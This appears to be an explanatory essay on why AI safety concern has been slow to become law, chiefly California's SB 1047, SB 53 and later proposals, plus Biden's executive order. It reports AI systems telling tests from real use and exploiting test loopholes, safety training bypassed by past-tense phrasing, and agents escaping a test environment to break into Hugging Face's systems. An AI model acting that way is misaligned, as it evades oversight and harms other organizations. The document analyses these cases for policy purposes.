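# Why concern about AI safety has been slow to become law and policy incentives

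## What was hoped for, and how to measure the delay

AI safety is the effort to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through misuse, malfunction or a loss of human control. Since 2023 the debate has centred on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, which a few companies build at a cost of hundreds of millions of dollars. In November 2023, governments at the first AI Safety Summit, held at Bletchley Park in England, declared that "particular safety risks arise at the 'frontier' of AI" and asked for a shared scientific account of those risks. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), the second edition of that account, had contributions from more than 100 experts. It found that most risk management was still voluntary and that only a few jurisdictions had begun to write parts of it into law.

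### The forms a policy incentive can take

A policy incentive is any public measure that changes what a developer gains or loses by acting safely or usefully. Companies need these incentives because they bear the cost of caution themselves, while an unsafe system mostly harms other people. Bengio and colleagues point out that a developer that holds a model back for more testing may lose customers to a less careful rival.

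Most proposals aim to limit harm. The simplest is a duty, such as the one in California's SB 53, a 2025 law that requires frontier developers to publish a safety policy. A fine penalizes breaking a duty, and the European Union's AI Act sets its largest fines as a share of a company's worldwide turnover. An approval rule keeps a product off the market until its maker shows it is safe. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on risks from powerful technology, asked for such a rule in an interview with Albergotti (2023), *Author of ‘pause AI’ letter reflects on its impact*. He wanted an AI counterpart to the FDA, the US agency that decides whether a drug can be sold. He also wanted clearer liability for companies whose systems cause mass harm, and checks on who buys very large numbers of AI chips. A tax would work similarly, for instance a levy on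 the computing power used in the largest training runs.

Other measures steer developers towards beneficial uses by paying for them. A subsidy can fund safety research that companies would not fund themselves. A government can also promise to buy something before it exists. Miles Brundage formerly led policy research at OpenAI and now runs AVERI, which promotes outside audits of AI companies. In *We're in Triage Mode for AI Policy*, he says that large advance orders for vaccines would help to have them ready if someone used AI to start a pandemic. He counts this among the chances that governments missed in 2025, along with making germ-killing ultraviolet light cheaper and making a serious effort to patch open-source software before attackers with AI tools find the holes.

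To limit harm by law, a regulator needs some way to tell a dangerous model from a safe one, whereas paying for benefits such as vaccines or software patches takes a budget but no such test. If scientific uncertainty fully explained the delay in policy, this spending should have come early, and on Brundage's account it did not.

### What people expected, and by when

Concern about AI safety predates ChatGPT. In *The Wisdom Race Is Heating Up*, Tegmark (2016) described a race between the growing power of technology and the growing wisdom with which people manage it. For most of history, he argued, people could learn to manage a technology after inventing it, as they did with fire extinguishers after fire and seat belts after cars. But with nuclear weapons, synthetic biology and future AI, the first big mistake might leave no chance to learn from it, so people need to learn how to manage them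 beforehand.

He blamed the lag on incentives that keep people in a bad Nash equilibrium, where nobody can do better by changing course alone, though everyone would be better off if they all changed together. He proposed "ever stronger incentives" for the people who develop and control a technology to put its beneficial use first. He was fairly hopeful at the time because research on beneficial AI had just attracted many millions of dollars in donations. The essay gives no timetable and proposes no particular law.

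The first widely known request with a timeframe came in March 2023, when the Future of Life Institute published an open letter calling for a six-month halt to training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Its backers included Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. Nobody paused, and six months later Tegmark told Albergotti that he had never expected an immediate pause and had mainly wanted to make it respectable to ask whether AI development should slow down. The letter succeeded by that test, and he cited the Senate hearings that followed, but the test is generous because the letter had asked for a pause. He was less cheerful about law, saying the technology was "moving much faster than the policymaking". He thought the proposals were ready and politicians now needed to act on them.

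In *Time's Up for AI Policy*, published in December 2024 on the day OpenAI announced its o3 model, Brundage wrote that the United States needed comprehensive AI regulation by the end of 2025, if not earlier. By then he also wanted far more AI engineers with security clearance in government, a better safety culture in companies, and progress in international talks on military AI. Governments' plans gave him some grounds for hope. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (February 2025) listed EU rules for general-purpose models due that summer, a frontier AI bill that the British government had promised for the same year, and a possible comprehensive law in China. The European rules began to apply in August 2025, but the British bill has yet to appear.

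In 2026 Brundage judged that the country was "running well behind" his goal. He now hopes for what he calls an 80/20 outcome, in which a rushed effort removes most of the risk, but he is not sure that even this is possible. *The End of the Beginning for AI Policy*, a 2025 essay in Tech Policy Press, had similarly described much awareness and many reports, but no obvious improvement in the chances of a comprehensive safety law.

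Tegmark and Brundage are advocates, and they set these deadlines themselves. Washington never undertook to regulate frontier AI comprehensively by the end of 2025, so the missed date shows how far events fell short of what worried experts thought necessary. Britain's case is different because the government itself made the promise.

### The pacing problem and its two relatives

Scholars of technology and law use the term "pacing problem" for the tendency of technology to change faster than the law that governs it. *The Moral Check* (Amin, Zinaida and Mohamad Ali, 2026) traces the idea to David Collingridge's 1980 work and to Marchant and colleagues in 2011.

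Compute thresholds show how AI rules can become outdated. Several laws and bills use the number of calculations in a model's training to decide whether they cover it. This was a reasonable guide while developers improved models mainly through larger training runs. Developers then found that letting a model compute for longer while it answers could also produce large gains, and a training threshold does not count those calculations. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argues that the drafters of the EU AI Act repeatedly wrote rules for the technical approach of the day, and the field then moved on. He thinks SB 1047, the broad California bill of 2024, would have had the same problem within a year if it had become law.

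Working faster would not, alone, free a legislature from the Collingridge dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to steer, but a legislature that acts then must do so before anyone knows enough about the effects to steer it well. By the time the effects are plain, companies and customers have built so much around the technology that changing course is expensive.

Bengio and colleagues call the resulting choice for policymakers the evidence dilemma. Policymakers can act before a risk is well understood and perhaps entrench rules that are useless or even harmful, or they can wait for conclusive evidence and leave society exposed in the meantime. In *Radical Optionality*, Winter and Bullock (2026) propose a middle course, close to the argument for waiting, in which the government avoids heavy regulation for now but builds up its ability to regulate competently if the need becomes clear.

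That ability is in short supply. The International AI Safety Report sorts the obstacles into gaps in scientific understanding, information that companies hold and outsiders lack, market failures, and weak or poorly coordinated institutions. According to the report, the best AI systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Some public bodies struggle to build enough technical capacity to engage with AI research, and others may not yet have grasped the scale of the change. A model built in one country can also cause harm in another, and firms can move to escape stricter rules.

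The report describes some easing. New transparency and incident-reporting rules may give governments better information, although the rules are too recent to judge. The report makes no policy recommendations, and because its evidence dates from before December 2025, it does not cover anything governments did in 2026.

### Capability, testing and law move at different speeds

Whether the law is "behind" depends on whether one compares it with what models can do or with what safety researchers can test and fix, since each of the three has its own timeline.

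The best-known measure of the first comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Its 50% time horizon is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes successfully half the time. METR times professionals on a set of tasks in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, then runs a model on the same tasks. It fits a curve that relates the model's chance of success to the human time and finds where the curve crosses 50%. The time horizon measures the difficulty of tasks and does not mean that a model can work alone for that long, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains.

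Suppose the horizon doubles every *d* months and a law takes *T* months from first draft to application. The horizon then grows by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) over that period. If the process takes three years, a doubling time of 7 months gives about 5.1 doublings, or roughly 35-fold growth, while a doubling time of 4 months gives nine doublings, or 512-fold growth. At the slower rate, models that could do one-hour tasks when drafting began would be doing tasks of about 35 hours by the end, nearly a working week. At the faster rate, they would be doing tasks of 512 hours, or roughly three months of full-time work.

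Which rate is right? METR's original paper, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), found a doubling about every seven months since 2019 and noted that the trend might have sped up since 2024. With more and longer tasks, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) put the doubling time at 196 days over the whole period, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. An account of METR's latest work, Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), gives four months, close to the rate since 2023. Small differences in the doubling time become very large ones over three years:

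| Doubling time | Basis | Doublings in three years | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | METR, since 2019, rounded | 5.1 | about 35-fold |
| 196 days | the same trend, unrounded | 5.6 | about 48-fold |
| 131 days | METR, since 2023 | 8.4 | about 330-fold |
| 4 months | Newsroom America | 9 | 512-fold |
| 89 days | METR, since 2024 | 12.3 | about 5,000-fold |

The bottom row should not be read as a forecast, since it only extends a trend of about two years over the next three. The measurements are also less reliable at longer horizons. In May 2026 METR warned that values above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Of the 31 tasks in the January suite that take people eight hours or more, METR had timed people on only five and estimated the rest. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) suggests that correcting for errors in the human times could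 lower the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could plausibly be anywhere from zero to 60%. The newest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), adds in the rest of its title that the capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

This matters less for the legislative example, because the growth factor depends only on the doubling time. A pseudonymous reanalysis by ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried, whereas a plausible systematic error in the human task times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The author published the code, almost all of it written by AI, and flagged one possible bias that could be checked only with METR's data.

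A more serious objection, held by the technology writer Ramez Naam, is that benchmark tasks are tidier than real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that projections from METR's chart badly overstate the length of real research tasks that AI can finish, and that the gap is widening. The figures in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) support at least his first claim. OpenAI estimates that its agents completed 46% of its two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own in October 2026, so the task length at which they succeed half the time lies somewhere near that range, well short of 16 hours. But that success rate was up from 23% in March, and the rate for four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13% to 35%. Even on this measure, success rates at least doubled in seven months, which is less time than most major bills need to get through a legislature, so the pacing problem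 remains.

Testing has not kept up with capability. Bengio and colleagues describe an evaluation gap, in which a model's results in pre-release tests do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be in the world. Some models can tell a test from real use, and some exploit loopholes in the tests. Researchers have also got past safety training with simple tricks, such as putting a harmful request into the past tense. Engineers in older safety-critical industries often have to meet a numerical standard of reliability, but computer scientists cannot yet give a comparable assurance that a model will avoid a particular harmful behaviour.

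AI may also help the testers less than it helps the developers. In METR's November update, according to Newsroom America, models had to design new evaluations, and METR's researchers judged none of them useful. Models did better at coding, where a computer can check the answer.

Limited access also constrains testing. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic in the autumn of 2026 and concluded, very roughly, that AI development there was running at twice its earlier pace, mostly because of help from AI models. Readers cannot check this estimate. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers go faster. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that companies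 still decide whether to let outside evaluators in, while audit requirements slowly take shape in state laws and in Congress. Lawmakers would like better evidence before they impose strict duties, but some of that evidence will stay inside the companies until a law obliges them to share it.

### What counts as delay

A useful measure of delay is the time from the day a government officially acknowledges a risk to the day a duty concerning that risk applies and someone can enforce it. For the governments that signed the Bletchley declaration, that period began on 1 November 2023 at the latest. By 4 December 2026, 37 months had passed, slightly longer than the three years in the example. Where no duty exists yet, the delay is the time that has passed so far.

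Each part of the definition excludes something that people often count as progress. A bill is only a proposal, and most bills never pass. Even a law that has passed may not apply for years, as with parts of the EU AI Act, and once a duty applies, there may be no regulator able to punish a breach. The duty must also match the risk. An obligation to publish a safety policy ends the delay for disclosure but not for testing, because a company can publish a policy and test very little. Duties can also be removed. In January 2025 the Trump administration rescinded the executive order that had been the main US framework for frontier AI.

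Counting the delay from a declaration is open to dispute, because signing one takes little effort and governments sign many. A long delay is also not necessarily a mistake. A government that spends three years hiring engineers and learning to run evaluations is in a better position than one that does nothing in that time, but the measured delay is the same for both. Each country's technical capacity therefore needs to be assessed separately.

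Counting laws is more misleading still. Brundage grants that American states passed AI laws in 2025 but still puts the country close to zero. He says that industry lobbying watered down both SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, and that many other state laws address less urgent risks or do more harm than good. A company can comply with SB 53 by publishing a poor safety policy, and no outsider has to check whether the company follows it. Brundage works to expand auditing, so he has reason to emphasize the missing check, but anyone can confirm what the law requires.

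A new law can even reduce overall protection. In *The Storm Clouds Looming Past the State Moratorium*, the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, warns of a federal law that would set basic transparency rules but bar states from adding stricter ones, which lawyers call preemption. Anyone measuring progress by the number of statutes would count such a law as a gain, even if it cancelled stronger duties in several states.

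## California: a broad bill vetoed, a narrow law passed, and a return to the broad bill

According to the Governor of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026), 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in California, so a state law can bind most of the leading companies while Congress does nothing. In 2024 the state's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill with broad safety duties for frontier models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. A year later he signed a much narrower law. By the autumn of 2026 he was asking for many of the powers he had rejected in SB 1047.

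### What SB 1047 would have required

Scott Wiener, a Democratic state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. In its final form, it covered any model whose training took more than 10^26 calculations and cost more than $100 million, a size that no model was publicly known to have reached. It also covered versions of these models made by further training, if that training was itself very large and cost more than $10 million. From 2027, a state agency could change the computing thresholds.

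Before training began, the bill required a developer to write a safety and security protocol, guard the model against theft and be able to shut it down completely, including every copy the developer controlled. Before release, the developer had to test whether the model could cause a "critical harm" or materially help someone else to cause one. Critical harms included mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; mass casualties or at least $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure or from serious crimes that a model committed with little human oversight; and other harms of similar gravity. The bill prohibited release if an unreasonable risk of such harm remained. Under the bill, a company could therefore break the law by releasing a dangerous model even if it had published an excellent safety plan.

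Each developer would have had to report safety incidents to the state's attorney general within 72 hours and, from 2026, hire an independent auditor every year. If a violation killed or injured someone, damaged property or posed an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought a fine of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and up to 30% for later violations. For the cheapest model covered, the maximum fines would have been $10 million and $30 million.

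The bill would also have protected whistleblowers, made cloud companies check who was buying enough computing to train a covered model, and created a Board of Frontier Models. It included plans for CalCompute, a public computing cluster for research meant to spread the benefits of AI, but only if a later budget paid for it.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode Justice and Economic Security California Action. The AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio supported it, as did Elon Musk, who runs an AI company. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, and OpenAI argued that such rules belonged in federal law. Some of the most damaging opposition came from Wiener's own party. Eight of California's Democrats in Congress took the unusual step of intervening on a state bill (Pho, 2026, *California's first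 AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One of their complaints was that the bill relied on testing standards that did not yet exist.

Anthropic took a middle position and asked for changes in July. In August, Wiener accepted several of them. He dropped a planned new regulator and removed the attorney general's power to seek penalties for poor safety practices before they had caused harm or imminent danger. Anthropic then wrote to Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The concessions did not win over the other large companies.

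The Senate had passed an earlier version by 32 votes to 1 in May. The Assembly passed the amended bill by 48 to 16 on 28 August, and the Senate agreed to the changes the next day. The governor was then the last person who could stop the bill. Overriding a veto would have taken two-thirds of each house. In the 80-member Assembly that meant 54 votes, six more than the bill had received. The legislature had not overridden a governor for more than 40 years.

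### The veto and the replies to it

Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. In his message to the Senate, he objected mainly that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. He wrote that this could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous.

Supporters answered that severe dangers would probably appear first in the most capable models. The size limits also spared start-ups and universities, which many opponents said they wanted to protect. A state agency could revise the computing figure as the field changed. Newsom had a point about size, since some later gains came from computing that a training threshold does not count. But the natural fix was a wider bill, which the companies lobbying him would have liked even less.

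He also complained that the bill applied strict rules to even a large model's simple functions, whether or not the setting was risky or the data sensitive. The bill's supporters thought he had misunderstood the danger. A developer tests a general-purpose model before release, when it cannot know whether a customer will use the model to answer emails or to look for weaknesses in a power company's network. Rules for risky settings make sense for hiring or medical decisions, but they come too late if the model itself can help someone build a weapon.

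Newsom's other main argument in the message was that any law should rest on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of what AI systems could do and where they were heading. Wiener replied that leading AI experts had helped to write the bill and that it was absurd to call it unscientific. He also noted that Newsom faulted the bill both for going too far and for not going far enough. The exchange reflects the evidence dilemma, although the bill would have produced some of the missing evidence by requiring tests before release.

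Fear of hurting the industry may have influenced Newsom's veto more than his message suggests. Twelve days before the veto, at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, he said he worried about a chilling effect on AI development, especially on developers who publish their models for anyone to use.

He still acknowledged the danger, writing that the state must not wait for a major catastrophe before protecting the public. California's delay therefore began no later than the day of the veto.

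### An expert report and a law built on disclosure

When he vetoed the bill, Newsom asked a group of academics to work out what should replace it. The group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, who had publicly opposed SB 1047; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, then head of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank. In June 2025 the group published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which drew on experiments, simulations and the history of earlier technologies.

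The report's approach is known as "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie study of how to put it into practice, explains the reasoning. Companies hold most of the technical expertise, so the government trusts them to design their own risk management but makes them disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. The first law need not settle how dangerous the models are, because its main purpose is to produce information for the next one.

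This works only if someone checks. According to CalMatters, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the state government, the 2025 experts concluded that the industry needed evaluations by an independent third party. The law that followed did not require such evaluations.

Wiener had introduced that law, SB 53, in January 2025 as a modest bill on whistleblowers and CalCompute. He added the rules for developers in July, a few weeks after the experts reported, and MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* suggests that the report may have given him the go-ahead. The Senate's 37–0 vote in May, recorded in LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), was therefore on the modest version. The Assembly passed the final text by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

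The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) kept the threshold of 10^26 training calculations for a frontier model. The count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). Anyone who trains such a model, or starts to, is a "frontier developer". A developer whose group had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year is a "large frontier developer", and most of the duties apply only to these companies.

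A large developer must write, publish and follow a safety framework that explains, among other things, how it tests for catastrophic risk, how it protects unreleased models from theft, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it manages the risk that models used inside the company will get around human oversight. It must review the framework every year and publish any important change, with the reasons for it, within 30 days. When it releases a new model, it must summarize its risk assessments and disclose how much outsiders were involved in them. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries, by default every three months, of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models.

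"Catastrophic risk" means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or evades its developer's or user's control. A developer has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

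Only the attorney general can sue for a breach, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is no more than about 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. The penalties apply only to large developers. A well-funded laboratory with few sales must still report a critical safety incident, but it faces no fine under this law if it fails to do so.

Wiener gave up a great deal to get SB 53 passed. The law does not ban releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or require audits. A version from the summer of 2025 would still have required yearly audits from 2030, but legislators removed that requirement before the final vote. The law kept CalCompute, again on condition that a budget funded it, and in November 2026 experts were still proposing ways to pay for it.

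These concessions largely explain why the bill passed. The California State Assembly's analysis called it "much narrower than its predecessor" and "very light-touch". The law firm Fisher Phillips, in *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*, reported that observers expected Newsom to accept it because it replaced engineering requirements with disclosure and closely followed the plan he had asked for. Anthropic endorsed the bill, and the big companies had less to object to because they already published their own safety frameworks.

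Newsom's main stated objection to SB 1047 explains much less. He had criticized a threshold based on model size, yet SB 53 kept the same computing threshold and added a revenue test that excludes still more companies. SB 53 does provide for a yearly review of its definitions, starting in January 2027, but SB 1047 had also allowed for updates. The experts' work may have changed his mind about thresholds, but the provisions dropped between the two bills were mostly those that would have cost developers money or limited what they could release.

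Disclosure can still be useful, because outsiders can check whether a company keeps its published promises. In September 2026 the Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 at least three times. Nolan and Forlini (2026) describe the complaint in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*. In its May 2026 framework, OpenAI promised to place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of cyberattacks, weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. It then released a preview of GPT-5.6, GPT-5.6 itself and GPT-6 Astra without publishing their tiers.

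OpenAI told the reporters it was confident of its compliance. It had assessed the models under its Preparedness Framework, an older set of rules that, according to the Midas Project, does not cover loss of control. No court has ruled on the complaint. If the complaint is correct, the law has exposed an omission that might otherwise have gone unnoticed. The case also shows that companies have an incentive to promise less in their frameworks, because they then have fewer ways to break the law.

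### Why the July 2026 break-in fell outside the law

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a closed environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The state said the incident did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold, according to Pho, but OpenAI made it public anyway.

The reason lies in the definition of a critical safety incident, which has four branches. Three of them require grave harm to have happened already:

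- somebody gains unauthorized access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, or alters or steals them, and this leads to death or bodily injury;
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or bodily injury.

The agents' behaviour in the break-in resembled what the law describes under catastrophic risk, which includes unsupervised cyberattacks and models that evade control. But it did too little damage to count under the law, since no one reported a death or injury, or losses anywhere near $1 billion.

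The remaining branch applies, even without injury, when a model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. An exception covers evaluations "designed to elicit this behavior". That wording is narrower than the description given by KQED, San Francisco's public broadcaster, which reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. OpenAI was testing the models' ability to carry out cyberattacks, as Diario TI's *OpenAI pide reforzar vigilancia de modelos avanzados* explains, and such a test is not obviously designed to make a model deceive its developer.

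If the exception does not apply, two questions remain: whether escaping through a software flaw counts as deceiving the developer, and whether the episode demonstrated a higher risk of catastrophe. An official could reasonably answer no to the first, since exploiting a flaw is different from deceiving someone, but the second is harder to dismiss. The company judges both questions first, because it decides whether to file a report.

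The law also defines a critical safety incident in two ways. The theft of model weights counts for reporting to the state only if somebody is hurt, but in the section that protects whistleblowers, property damage alone is enough. Even this wider definition would not have covered the July break-in, because the agents attacked another company's systems.

SB 1047 would probably have required a report. Under the bill, an event counted as an incident if a model acted on its own in ways no user had requested, or if important controls failed, provided the event demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm, even if nobody was hurt. A company's lawyers could have disputed whether the risk had "demonstrably" increased, and a reporting rule would not have kept the agents inside their test environment. But the state could have expected a report within 72 hours, and compulsory audits would have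 begun in 2026.

SB 53 did not cover the other break-ins that came to light in 2026 either. Mission Local, the San Francisco news site for which Pho writes, notes that outside auditors produced much of the research on the hacks, but only because OpenAI chose to let them in. KQED asked how often models in development had escaped at companies that chose not to disclose it. SB 53 will not answer that question, because the emergency office's first public summary, due from January 2027, will be anonymous and will cover only incidents that officials have reviewed under the law's definition. "Trust but verify" was supposed to give legislators evidence about new dangers, but in its first year the law left the company to decide whether to report the most important new evidence.

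In Carnegie's study, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues accept part of this criticism. They say California must make sure it receives enough information about serious incidents and must strengthen its network of outside evaluators, but they still consider SB 53 a critical first step. Several of them have close ties to the policy or the industry. Cuéllar, who helped lead the 2025 expert group, now works for Anthropic, one adviser has moved to OpenAI, and another contributor has joined the emergency office that runs the reporting system.

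### The return to the broad bill

On 21 August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026). The company wanted developers to monitor models during training and evaluation, and to guard better against models that try to get around internal security.

Several news outlets presented OpenAI's request as a reversal on a law it had fought, but the bill it opposed in 2024 was SB 1047. Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* says the company opposed SB 53 that year, though SB 53 did not exist until January 2025. In August 2025 OpenAI wrote to Newsom asking him to align state rules with federal and international ones, and according to Diario TI the letter did not name SB 53. OpenAI had become friendlier to state regulation, but its request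 was limited. It defined "serious incidents" as conduct that could defeat another organization's security controls and expose that organization's confidential information. This would exclude a model that escaped control without putting anyone else's confidential information at risk. The two changes OpenAI asked for also did not include compulsory audits.

Newsom went further on 18 September. Executive order N-9-26 gave the Government Operations Agency, one of the state's main administrative bodies, until 16 November to study four possible changes with the help of national experts:

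- placing independent verification organisations, outside bodies that the state recognizes as competent to check a developer's safety claims, on site at every large developer;
- having such bodies verify the documents that companies must file;
- requiring a "kill switch" for frontier models and repeated checks that it works;
- widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include loss of control.

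The order also set deadlines for carrying out two new laws on auditors. Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, noted that the order revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier. That bill, SB 1047, had included provisions on audits, shutdown and incident reports that do not depend on injury. The order placed no duty on any developer and called only for an assessment of whether these changes to the law were technically feasible and likely to work.

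The agency's report, *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, proposed a plan that in several respects goes further than SB 1047. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) presented it on 18 November. The state would set minimum standards, so companies could no longer rely entirely on their own rules. Licensed verifiers would examine companies during training, development and deployment, and give the state their unredacted findings.

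CalMatters also reports that the state could revoke the licence of a verifier that was not independent or competent enough, and might choose which verifier assesses which company. A METR staff member told a state Senate hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies so that the companies will keep working with them. Having the state choose the verifier could reduce that pressure.

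A company would first need a tested plan for stopping its own models. Officials could use the shutdown power if there were compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control, and the company could not or would not act. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, the order would apply at once, but the company could challenge it in court and ask a judge to suspend it. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger and lift the order once the danger had passed. The report acknowledges, according to the Emirati newspaper Al Bayan, that officials would struggle to stop models already running on independent servers elsewhere.

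The plan's most novel part concerns recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design their own successors with little human input. Companies would report every quarter how much of their computing power goes to AI systems doing AI research, and the state could cap that share. SB 1047 had no similar provision. Neither bill's threshold would have helped, because each is based on a model's size rather than on what the model is doing.

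| Provision | SB 1047 (vetoed in 2024) | SB 53 (in force since January 2026) | November 2026 recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 training calculations and $100 million | Developers of models above 10^26 training calculations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue | Large frontier developers in most accounts; "all AI developers" in the governor's announcement |
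| Safety rules | Developer's own protocol, plus a duty of reasonable care | Developer's own published framework | Minimum standards set by the state |
| Dangerous models | No release if an unreasonable risk of critical harm remains | No ban on release | A court could make proof of compliance a condition of further development |
| Outside checks | Yearly audit from 2026 | None required | Continuing checks by state-licensed verifiers |
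| Shutdown | Developer must be able to do it | No rule | Tested plan, plus a state power to order it |
| What developers must report | Events that raise the risk of critical harm | Mainly events that have already caused death, injury or catastrophe | Any loss of control, harmful or not |
| Reporting deadline | 72 hours | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 48 hours; 24 hours if a catastrophe is imminent |
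| Largest fine | 10% of the cost of training computing, then 30% | $1 million per violation | Not given in the governor's announcement |
| AI systems doing AI research | No rule | No specific rule | Quarterly reports and a possible cap |

Anthropic, in a statement from Cuéllar, welcomed the plan's attention to independent evaluation. The governor-elect, Xavier Becerra, promised to put "full incident reporting and real shutdown authority into law". In the 80,000 Hours podcast episode *California has a solid plan to stop rogue AI*, Wiblin, who campaigns for such rules, calls the plan much stronger than anything he has seen a government propose. He also warns of several problems. Companies might relabel AI research as something else to escape the cap, so the law must define such research carefully. They might also sue, claiming that the rules restrict free speech, reach beyond California's borders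 or allow a shutdown without due process. There are too few qualified evaluators to examine every company in depth. When Becerra welcomed the report, he mentioned standards, verification, incident reports and shutdown, but not the cap.

On 23 November Newsom said his administration had drafted a bill and that he wanted legislators to pass it within 30 days, before he left office (Saxena, *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*). As of 4 December the legislature had not returned. Members can introduce new bills from 7 December, which leaves them little more than two weeks before the governor's deadline. Wiener will not be there to guide the bill through, because he has won a seat in Congress.

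The ordinary procedure is too slow for Newsom's timetable. In a regular session, the state constitution bars each house from acting on a bill until the 31st day after its introduction, so SB 53, introduced on 7 January 2025, could not move before 7 February. A bill introduced on 7 December would have to wait until January, after Newsom's term ends. Each house can waive the wait by a three-quarters vote, which is 60 votes in the Assembly and 30 in the Senate. Even SB 53, the light-touch law, passed with one vote fewer than that in each house.

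Even after a bill passes, it can take months to take effect. Wiblin explains that a law passed in the normal way in 2027 would take effect in January 2028, more than three years after the veto. The governor can call a special session, which avoids the 31-day wait and needs only a simple majority to pass a bill, but the law would still take effect about three months after the session ended. An urgency bill takes effect on the day the governor signs it, but it requires a two-thirds vote in each house. Democrats hold more than two-thirds of the seats in both houses, so they could pass one without Republican votes if few Democrats defected. In 2024, however, SB 1047 did not reach two-thirds in the Assembly despite a large Democratic majority.

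## Washington: an executive order revoked and bills that did not pass

The federal government imposed a safety duty on frontier developers before California did. On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit, President Joe Biden signed an executive order that required developers to report on their largest training runs. The duty lasted less than fifteen months. Members of Congress have since introduced dozens of AI bills (Bullis, 2026, *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*). No federal law yet requires a frontier developer to publish a safety plan, admit an outside auditor or report a loss of control.

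### A reporting duty that lasted less than fifteen months

Section 4.2 of Biden's order applied to any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10^26 calculations, or more than 10^23 if the model was trained mainly on biological sequence data. The company had to tell the government about its training runs, how it protected the model's weights from theft, and what it found in red-team tests, in which people deliberately try to make a model misbehave. It did not have to reach any particular result in those tests or hold back a model that did badly. The order resembled SB 53 in this respect, except that the reports went to officials, not the public.

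A president can impose duties on private companies only under a statute that Congress has already passed. The Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University that favours light regulation, pointed out in a critical paper that Biden relied on the Defense Production Act. This Cold War law gives presidents powers to secure the nation's defence, including the power to demand information from industry. For a companion rule on cloud computing, Biden used a law on international economic emergencies, as he told Congress in *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*. That rule was meant to make foreign resellers of American cloud services record their customers' identities, payment methods and internet addresses.

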